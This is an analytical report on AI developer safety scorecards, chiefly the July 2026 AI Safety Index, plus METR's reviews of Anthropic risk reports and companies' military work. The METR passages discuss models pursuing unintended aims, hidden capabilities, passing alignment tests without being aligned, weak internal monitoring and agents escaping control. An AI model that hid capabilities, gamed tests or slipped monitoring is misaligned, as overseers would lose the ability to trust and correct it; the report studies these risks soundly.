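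This does not show that the Chinese armed forces were running an AGI programme, but it does undermine a broader inference in the 2020 survey. The survey took the absence of large government projects to suggest that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Its English-language search, which found five China-led projects, was a poor basis for that inference.

So the narrow conclusion holds only for what was on the public record, and it was a poor guide to what came next. The armed forces did not need their own AGI programmes, because they could later buy access to general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose AGI projects were both classed as "unspecified" in 2020.

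### Was neglect of safety widespread?

Fitzgerald and colleagues' second, bolder conclusion was that the data were "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety", though they allowed that some projects may have worked on safety privately.

Dedicated safety work was rare in 2020, but the counts alone cannot establish this, since up to 78% of projects could have been active on safety. The conclusion depends on assuming that projects that said nothing about safety work were usually not doing any. For the reasons above, that assumption is sound for most of the field, and the low bar for counting a project as "active" strengthens the conclusion.

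"Neglect" is a stronger word because it implies that the projects should have been doing something. Of the 38 unspecified projects, 29 were in the two smallest size classes, with about 15 full-time staff or fewer, and some projects in the survey were one person's hobby. A hobbyist with no safety programme is not obviously negligent if the software has no prospect of becoming dangerous. The survey's defence would be that nobody could know this in advance, since a small, poorly funded group might get lucky and build AGI first. That worry was reasonable in 2020, but it looks less pressing now that the most capable models come from developers with enormous computing budgets.

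Larger projects were somewhat more likely to be active on safety. Of the 19 that were at least medium-sized, 7 (37%) were active, compared with 11 of the 53 smaller ones (21%). Among the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI were active, while Blue Brain's and the Human Brain Project's engagement with safety was unspecified.

Some large projects listed as "unspecified" did work on other kinds of safety. The Human Brain Project had published a report on how to restrict military uses of its open research, and Microsoft Research AI had a group that paid close attention to the safety of autonomous aircraft. Neither effort was AGI safety, and it was right not to count them, but the two organisations did not ignore the consequences of their work.

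A count of projects also doesn't measure how much safety work each one did. New Sapience, a small American company, was coded "active" on safety because of a vision statement and a white paper arguing that its design was safer than others. OpenAI and DeepMind, which were doing joint safety research, received the same code.

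## Scorecards that grade developers on safety

Scorecards cover far fewer developers than the project surveys, but they are meant to distinguish good safety work from poor. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of one scorecard, the AI Safety Index, since November 2024. In the July 2026 edition, no company got higher than a C+, and three of the nine failed.

### How the Index works

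The institute's staff chose the nine companies largely from the Arena leaderboard of April 11, 2026, then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on those tests |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents, military use |
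| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company's published policy identifies, measures, treats and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of models' instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying |

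The staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own documents, such as the reports they publish with new models, and the rest came from news reports, outside benchmarks and independent researchers. Survey answers from five companies added some detail, especially on whistleblowing policies, which were the subject of 16 of the 35 questions.

Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Their evidence sheets also explained Chinese regulation, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of voluntary publication.

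Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well, against a scale of absolute standards. The institute didn't set weights within a domain, so one reviewer could focus mostly on a company's legal structure and another on whistleblowing. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. The four indicators on existential safety therefore together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

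The institute keeps individual grades confidential. Nobody outside can tell whether a C came from general agreement or from one A and one F.

The choice of reviewers probably affects how high the grades are too. David Krueger, a panel member who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel from industry might have graded more generously, though it could well have ranked the companies similarly.

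### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
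| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored much lower on existential safety than on any other domain. Six failed, and none scored above a D+. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which did better than the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

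On risk assessment, the panel faulted every company for not running human uplift trials on its flagship model. These controlled experiments measure how much a model helps people do serious harm. The panel also found almost no independent checks on the companies' own tests, and companies paid some of the outside testers who evaluated their models.

Grades in the current harms domain depend heavily on both benchmarks and incidents. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost marks over lawsuits that link chatbots to suicides, and xAI failed the domain after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images, including of minors.

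Five of the nine companies have a safety framework. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have none, and the little credit they received in that domain came mostly from signing general commitments. The published frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework also lets the company's leaders overrule its internal safety advisers.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta shared details of its policy in the survey, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that bars a former employee from criticising the company.

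### Working out Anthropic's score

The Index uses the American grade-point scale, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six letters have these values:

| Domain | Letter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
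| **Total** | | **15.3** |

Dividing 15.3 by six gives 2.55, but the published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them to letter grades.

The institute also seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet the table gives a C+. Under this rule, a domain average of 2.6 would also appear as a C+, and converting that letter back to a number would understate the score by 0.3. Anthropic's letters understate its domain scores by 0.11 on average. For all nine companies, averaging the converted letters gives a figure below the published score, as expected if the institute always rounds down.

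Some differences in letter grade therefore reflect very small differences in score. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. The institute gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

Developers with the same letter grade can also have different scores. All three leaders have a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute ranks OpenAI first in that domain. Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's, although the letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

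The order of the top four is much firmer. By letter grade, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind better than Meta. Changing the weights of the domains would therefore have little effect on the order, except perhaps between companies ranked next to each other.

This doesn't hold lower in the ranking. The claim that xAI is less safe than Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai depends heavily on the current harms domain, without which xAI would rank above both on letter grades. I would treat the bottom five as a group.

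### Three other scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four subjects, which the Future of Life Institute borrowed for the safety frameworks domain of its Index. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%.

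AI Lab Watch, largely the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed what leading companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman last updated it on September 15, 2025, so it doesn't cover the changes companies made to their safety policies in 2026. Updates to a companion site, AI Safety Claims, which examined companies' arguments that their models were safe, stopped two weeks earlier.

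The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how much companies disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and how people use the finished product. The third edition, from December 2025, gave 13 companies scores out of 100. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | AI Lab Watch | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
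|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practice as a whole | Published safety frameworks | Work against catastrophic risk | Disclosure about models |
| Who judges | Seven outside reviewers | SaferAI's researchers | Mainly one person | A university-led team |
| Weights | Left to reviewers within each domain | Fixed | Fixed | One point per indicator |
| Result | Letter grade | Percentage | Percentage | Score out of 100 |
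| Last update | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2025 | December 2025 edition |

Fixed weights make a score easier to check, since a reader can see which criterion lost a company marks. They also require the compiler to decide what matters before the evidence is in. The Index's reviewers can respond to something unexpected, but nobody else could reproduce their grades.

Anthropic came first on the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch. The scorecards' agreement is weaker evidence than three independent scorecards would provide, because the Index took criteria and evidence on frameworks from SaferAI and some of its data on safety research from AI Lab Watch. An error in that shared material could raise Anthropic's standing on more than one scorecard.

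SaferAI and the Index's reviewers differ more in the scores they give than in how they rank developers. Both used the same four headings, but Anthropic's framework earned only 34% from SaferAI and a B-, which would normally suggest fairly good work, from the reviewers. A framework could do well on the reviewers' scale merely by being detailed, whereas SaferAI's criteria come from general risk management, where expectations are higher.

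The transparency index has a different leader, IBM, which scored 95, far ahead of the middling scores of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI Safety Index does not cover IBM because its models are not near the top of the leaderboard. A company can disclose nearly everything about a modest model without having faced the hardest safety problems. The two rankings are more alike at the bottom, since xAI tied for last place on transparency with 14 points.

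The two scorecards also cover different companies. Only five of the nine companies on the AI Safety Index have frameworks, so at least seven of the 12 companies SaferAI rates are not on the Index. SaferAI cannot rate companies such as Mistral or DeepSeek, which have no framework.

### Do the grades measure safety or disclosure?

The main objection to these scorecards is that they reward companies for publishing information. That is the purpose of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the AI Safety Index claims to grade safety practices.

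The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that its focus on documents may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

Some of the indicators are only loosely related to safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a position that a careful company might reject.

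Information sharing is also the domain with the highest grades. Its nine letter grades average 1.6, nearly a C-, compared with 0.4 for existential safety. Without this domain, Anthropic's average, calculated from the letter grades, falls from 2.55 to 2.40, and the top four developers stay in the same order.

That is only a partial test, because disclosure affects the other domains too. Reviewers cannot give marks for a whistleblowing policy they have never seen. For some of the lower-ranked companies, two reviewers interpreted the lack of information differently. One found "not much to evaluate" on whistleblowing, while the other gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

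The current harms domain is a better test because outsiders can run benchmarks on a model whether or not its developer cooperates. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both got a C- in it, their best grade in any domain and higher than Meta's, so their low overall scores may partly reflect how little they publish. Mistral failed current harms as well, so its last place is harder to attribute to a lack of published information.

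Disclosure can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only company to explain how the timing of its outside tests related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely. The reviewers criticised the delay. Other companies may have done the same or worse, but they did not explain their timing, so the reviewers could not criticise it.

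Disclosure still has some value as a measure. If a company won't say how it tests a dangerous model, outsiders have no good reason to assume that it tests well. But a high grade may reflect good safety work or only good documentation, and public evidence can't establish which.

### A check from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tested the public evidence about Anthropic by comparing it with what the company knows privately. Anthropic scores highest on the Index for information sharing.

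Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It supports this with eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from certain kinds of misalignment. A long appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of the models, by reviewing activity afterwards and blocking some actions.

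The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report has redactions, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

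Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than a reader of that version would suppose. An outside reviewer grading Anthropic on the published material could therefore have overrated its monitoring.

How much this matters for the Index is less clear. Anthropic got only a D+ on existential safety, where internal monitoring is one of four indicators, so the reviewers were hardly generous. They also finished collecting evidence two months before the August report. METR's review was fairly light, and METR had no access to Anthropic beyond the internal report. The review gives good reason to doubt public evidence about monitoring, but no reason to raise or lower Anthropic's grade by a particular amount.

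A second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording sounded more certain than the private wording, though it was not false.

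The difference could matter for safety decisions, because companies use such figures to decide when they need stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

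METR also had doubts about the earlier, February 2026 report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

Private evidence does not always change an assessment's conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text.

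In both of the August cases, though, the published version was more reassuring. Two cases from one company, Anthropic, are too few to estimate how often this happens. They are still a reason for caution about the other companies on the Index, since reviewers credit Anthropic with the most openness. Five of the nine (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai) were not part of METR's pilot.

### What the inside evaluators may publish

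How much of this reaches the public depends on the terms of access. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms on October 15, under which a METR team would get access much like an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can no longer block their reports but can still require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

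Anthropic defends the redactions by saying that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but the second is also convenient for the company because it can be used to justify withholding a lot of information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, gives an idea of how the rights work in practice. The evaluators could freely state their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could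 and could not discuss. Some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, each with a set scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

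*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a safety verdict needs to come with its evidence because the science of measuring these risks is too young. An accountant can audit a company in private and publish a one-line opinion, since everyone knows roughly what the audit involved. There is no agreed method for judging whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to pass them. Cotra worries that people cannot develop shared standards by trusting the private judgement of a few experts.

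METR's experience supports this. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it. EconoTimes reported a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

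Still, a redacted report from someone who has seen the files is better than a company's unexamined account. It also gives scorecard compilers notice, which they have lacked, that important evidence exists but is missing. They could then mark a grade as provisional, much as the project surveys used "unspecified", instead of treating a company's published documents as a full account of its safety work.

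## Published entries on each developer's military work

The July 2026 AI Safety Index is the first edition with a dated list of military work for each company it grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, six of the nine (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) openly supply armed forces or work with them. US officials accuse the other three, the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, of helping China's military. Alibaba and Z.ai deny this, and DeepSeek has not answered questions about it.

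### What the entries contain

The lists are the evidence for an indicator called "Military Use of AI". The Future of Life Institute defines it as the extent to which a company supplies, develops or partners on AI for military purposes, such as targeting, surveillance, autonomous weapons or battlefield decisions. The definition also covers the policies, openness and safeguards that govern this work.

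The institute argues for tracking developers' military work because AI failures in war can kill people, escalate conflicts and weaken human control over the use of force. Defence contracts may also encourage companies to put speed ahead of safety and loosen their usage rules. A dated record lets readers check whether a company has allowed uses it said it would refuse.

Each entry opens with a short summary of the company's position. It then lists "Major Engagements", usually with a date and a link for each, followed by the company's latest public stance.

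According to a note above the entries, some items have stronger evidence than others. Official contracts and company announcements are well documented, but some items are based on press reports or accusations that the companies dispute. The institute doesn't rate individual items, so readers have to follow the links and judge the evidence themselves.

It puts the accusations against Z.ai and Alibaba under a separate heading, "Alleged Engagement (disputed by the company)". DeepSeek's entry has no such heading, even though part of it also rests on a US official's accusation. DeepSeek never replied, so there was no denial to record. A possible link between Anthropic's model and an air strike in Iran is also listed as an ordinary engagement, though Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link. Use of the heading seems to depend more on whether a company has objected than on how good the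 evidence is.

Some dates need checking before reuse. The institute dates Mistral's agreement with the French armed forces ministry to January 2026, but Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* puts the formal notification in December 2025. The accusation against DeepSeek is dated May 2025 but links to a Reuters report from June 23. An item about a senator's letter of March 16, 2026 links to an Axios article published three weeks earlier. OpenAI's entry lists two $200 million Pentagon awards, a month apart and with nearly identical descriptions, which may be one award listed twice.

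These slips don't change the overall picture of any company, but they would matter to someone checking whether a policy change came before or after a contract. The evidence also stops on June 3, 2026, so by December the entries were six months out of date.

### Three policy reversals

OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their published rules on military use within about 13 months.

| Company | Date | Earlier rule | New rule |
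|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 10, 2024 | No weapons development and no "military and warfare" use | No developing or using weapons |
| Meta | November 4, 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage use of its Llama models | The same ban, with exceptions for the US and certain allies |
| Google | February 4, 2025 | A pledge not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms | No such pledge |

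OpenAI's change is the easiest to verify, because The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* shows screenshots of the policy before and after the change. The old text banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text prohibits users from harming themselves or others and gives weapons as one example.

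OpenAI presented the removal of its ban on "military and warfare" uses as part of a rewrite to make the policy clearer. Spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say whether the policy's ban on harm covered all military use, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Felix later said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

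OpenAI's work with DARPA seems to have begun before the company changed its policy. In a statement carried by Army Technology, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was "already working with DARPA" on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. OpenAI may therefore have changed the policy to fit work it was already doing. The Future of Life Institute's entry lists the policy change before the DARPA work, which could give the impression that the change came first.

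Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. The change loosened the policy, since much military activity is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not directly develop weapons.

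It is less clear how much OpenAI's old ban on military use achieved. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Days after the policy changed, the outlet's review of custom chatbots suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. A written ban is better evidence of what a company wants to be seen to allow than of whether any military uses its products.

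Meta kept its general ban on military use but made exceptions. In November 2024 it allowed US government agencies, defence contractors and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) to use Llama, its family of models that anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta extended this permission in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the EU's institutions.

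Meta is also working with Anduril, a US maker of drones and other weapons, on headsets for soldiers, and Anduril won a $159 million Army contract to develop a prototype with Meta. The plans include letting a soldier order a drone strike by voice and eye movement, with approval from the chain of command. Meta's entry also lists a $500 million Pentagon contract for Scale AI, a data company that Meta has invested in. This is a much weaker tie, because the contract is little evidence of what Meta itself does.

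Google's old pledge did not ban all military work. While it was in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to Israel's government and military. In December 2022, Google also won a place on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google therefore already had military customers when it deleted the pledge in February 2025, and the deletion removed a limit on what it might do for them. In its blog post, Google cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

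DeepMind's position was stricter because the terms of its sale to Google banned military use. The entry doesn't give an end date for the ban. The ban evidently no longer holds, since the Pentagon has agreed to use Gemini, which DeepMind develops, on classified networks.

In its key findings, the institute describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had banned military applications and gradually reversed course. OpenAI fits this description well, and so does DeepMind if the terms of its sale count as a ban. But Meta still has its general ban, and Google as a whole had only promised to avoid certain uses. Anthropic's entry contains no earlier ban, and its summary describes the company as an early mover on national security.

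Defence work at all three companies grew after they changed their rules. OpenAI, for instance, partnered with Anduril on defences against drones in December 2024. But the Pentagon's interest in language models was growing over the same period, so the rule changes may have been more a response to demand than a cause of the deals.

### Companies with no ban to reverse

As far as their entries show, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral took on defence work without first dropping a published ban. The three companies set very different limits.

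In November 2024, Anthropic joined Amazon and the defence software company Palantir to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. In June 2025, it launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that "refuse less" when handling classified material. Agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using these models.

Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to these limits and designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and the resulting litigation was still unresolved on June 1, according to Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*. The Future of Life Institute cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Claude Mythos Preview after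 the designation.

The most serious item in Anthropic's entry, and one of the least certain, concerns the US military's strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. The Washington Post's reporting suggested that Claude, running inside a targeting system called Maven, may have been involved in selecting the school. The entry gives a death toll of 175 to 180, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. The US military was still investigating when the institute finished collecting evidence.

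Dario Amodei's response shows how narrow Anthropic's two red lines are. He did not know how the military had used the system, but argued that the use did not cross either red line because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a model could help choose targets for a large bombing campaign without crossing either one. The indicator's definition includes battlefield decision support, most of which Anthropic's red lines do not prohibit.

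xAI has pursued government work more openly than any other US company on the list. It launched "xAI for Government" in July 2025, and in September it offered its Grok models to every federal agency for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. In December the Pentagon chose xAI for GenAI.mil, a set of AI tools for about 3 million military and civilian staff. The company talks about bringing AI "directly to the warfighter" and has put little emphasis on safeguards or limits.

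The institute's summary goes further and attributes to xAI a commitment to military AI "without ideological constraints". Its own entry for xAI attributes those words not to the company but to Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, who was announcing that Grok would run on the Pentagon's network. The phrase is a fair guide to what the Pentagon wanted. Although millions of staff were offered access to Grok, the military was not yet using the model when Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about its access to classified networks, according to a Pentagon official, who said it had only been brought on board.

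Mistral, a French company, works with Helsing, a European maker of strike drones, on models that help military equipment interpret its surroundings. It also has defence agreements with Singapore, Luxembourg and France. One of its Singaporean partners is DSO, the defence research organisation behind DSO-CA, an AGI project in Baum's 2017 survey.

The institute describes the French deal as a cooperation pact, but Army Recognition describes a broader three-year contract that gives all the armed services and several state research bodies access to Mistral's models, AI assistants and document tools. The ministry can run the software on its own premises or in a private cloud, which keeps its data under French control.

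Defence makes up 10–15% of Mistral's revenue. None of the other eight entries gives such a figure. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told reporters that "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business" and that a defence ministry has more legitimacy to make them. He accepts that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers, but has signalled that its smaller models could go into drones and autonomous weapons.

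The other companies fall between Anthropic and Mistral. OpenAI relies on the wording of its contract, existing law and a rule that its models run only in the cloud. Google says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it did not publicly press the Pentagon for firm guarantees. Meta asks governments to follow international law. These are all the companies' own statements, and the entries contain almost no evidence of whether anyone enforces them.

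### The disputed Chinese cases

The accusations against the three Chinese companies come mainly from the US government, which regards China as a rival. The government has its own reasons to make them, and the companies have obvious reasons to deny them. The evidence differs for each company.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, faces the most formal accusation. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it and ten affiliates to the Entity List, so American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them, which the department refuses by default. The department said, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, that the companies advance China's military modernisation through AI research. The quoted passage does not mention a specific contract, product or military unit. Z.ai said that it "strongly disagrees" and that the decision had no factual basis.

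The listing is firm evidence of what the US government decided, and it has legal consequences whether or not the accusation is true. It is weaker evidence that Z.ai works for the Chinese military, because outsiders cannot see the basis for the decision.

Alibaba's entry includes both an acknowledged business link and more recent allegations. In 2015 Alibaba and Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms manufacturer, co-founded Qianxun SI, and in 2019 they worked together on uses of China's satellite navigation system. Satellite navigation also has many civilian uses.

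In October 2025 the US Deputy Defense Secretary, Stephen Feinberg, told Congress that the Pentagon had concluded Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that aid China's military. The next month the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper could not independently verify the claims. Alibaba called them "completely false" and suggested that whoever leaked the memo wanted to damage a trade deal.

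Parts of China's defence sector almost certainly use DeepSeek's models. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that could carry out combat support on its own. The institute, citing Reuters, describes the vehicle as powered by DeepSeek. The South China Morning Post reported the next month that the People's Liberation Army was using DeepSeek's models for non-combat work, including in its hospitals.

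However, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them. Norinco could have built its vehicle without contacting the company. Military use of an openly released model does not by itself show that the developer worked with the military.

The US official accused DeepSeek of giving China's military and intelligence services access to more than its open models. This accusation matters more because, if true, such access would be a direct tie. The institute offers no documents to support it, and as of June 2026 the United States had not put DeepSeek on any trade blacklist.

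### Applying the 2020 rule to the nine companies

The table applies the rule on military connections from Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey to the evidence in the July 2026 Index. Under this rule, any tie counts as a "yes" and a "no" needs positive evidence. This allows a rough comparison between these companies and earlier AGI projects.

| Company | Main evidence | Code in 2020 | Code now |
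|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pentagon agreement to develop prototypes | Not in the survey | Yes |
| OpenAI | DARPA work; Pentagon agreements | Unspecified | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Pentagon deal to use Gemini on classified networks | Unspecified | Yes |
| Meta | Army pilot; soldiers' headsets with Anduril | Unspecified (CommAI) | Yes |
| xAI | Pentagon agreement; GenAI.mil | Not in the survey | Yes |
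| Mistral | Contracts with several armed forces | Not in the survey | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Military use of its open models; a US accusation | Not in the survey | Unspecified |
| Z.ai | Entity List; denial | Not in the survey | Unspecified |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company's work with Norinco; US accusations; denial | Not in the survey | Unspecified |

Six of the nine entries are "yes", or 67%, and the true share is between that and 100%. The equivalent range in 2020 was 12.5% to 97%. Most of the 72 projects in that survey were small, so the two ranges cannot be used to measure how quickly military ties spread across the field.

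The three developers that appear in both records give a better comparison. OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's CommAI project were listed as "unspecified" in 2020, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are now all listed as "yes". Some of this change may reflect better disclosure, since companies now announce defence deals they might once have kept private. Most of it is probably real, because the main agreements date from 2024 or later and all three companies changed their rules to allow more military work.

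Google DeepMind is the least straightforward "yes". Google holds the contracts, and in practice the 2020 survey did not count a parent company's military ties, so on a strict reading DeepMind would still be "unspecified". But the military is buying access to DeepMind's own model, which is a much closer connection than a contract elsewhere in Google.

Alibaba is "unspecified" for a similar reason. The work with Norinco belongs to the parent company, and a partnership with an arms manufacturer was not enough for a "yes" in the 2020 survey, as its coding of Intelligent Artifacts shows.

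The rule works badly when a government alleges a military tie and the company denies it. Coding Z.ai "yes" would mean accepting the US government's claim without seeing its evidence. Coding it "no" would mean relying entirely on the company, whose reply disputed the decision but did not say that it never works with the military. The remaining option, "unspecified", would group Z.ai with hobbyist projects that face no such allegation.

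A fourth code, "alleged", would fix this if the compiler also recorded who made the accusation, what evidence they published and how the company replied. The code would also need to cover companies that don't respond, so that DeepSeek would not be put in a different category just because it ignored reporters.

The "yes" code has also become less informative. In 2020 it mostly applied to university groups with research grants. Now it covers both a company that earns a tenth or more of its revenue from defence and one in court with its main military customer. A new survey would probably be more informative if it recorded what the military uses a developer's models for, which uses the developer refuses, and how much money is involved.

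### How much the indicator affects the grades

"Military Use of AI" is one of nine indicators in the current harms domain, and each of the six domains counts equally towards the overall score. If reviewers gave all nine indicators the same weight, its share of the overall score would be:

1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54, or about 1.9%

At a weight of 1/54, moving from an F (0) to an A (4.0) on military use alone would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so no change on this indicator could reverse their order. A change could matter in closer cases, since Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, and OpenAI would have reached a C+ if its military use grade had been slightly more than one full letter higher.

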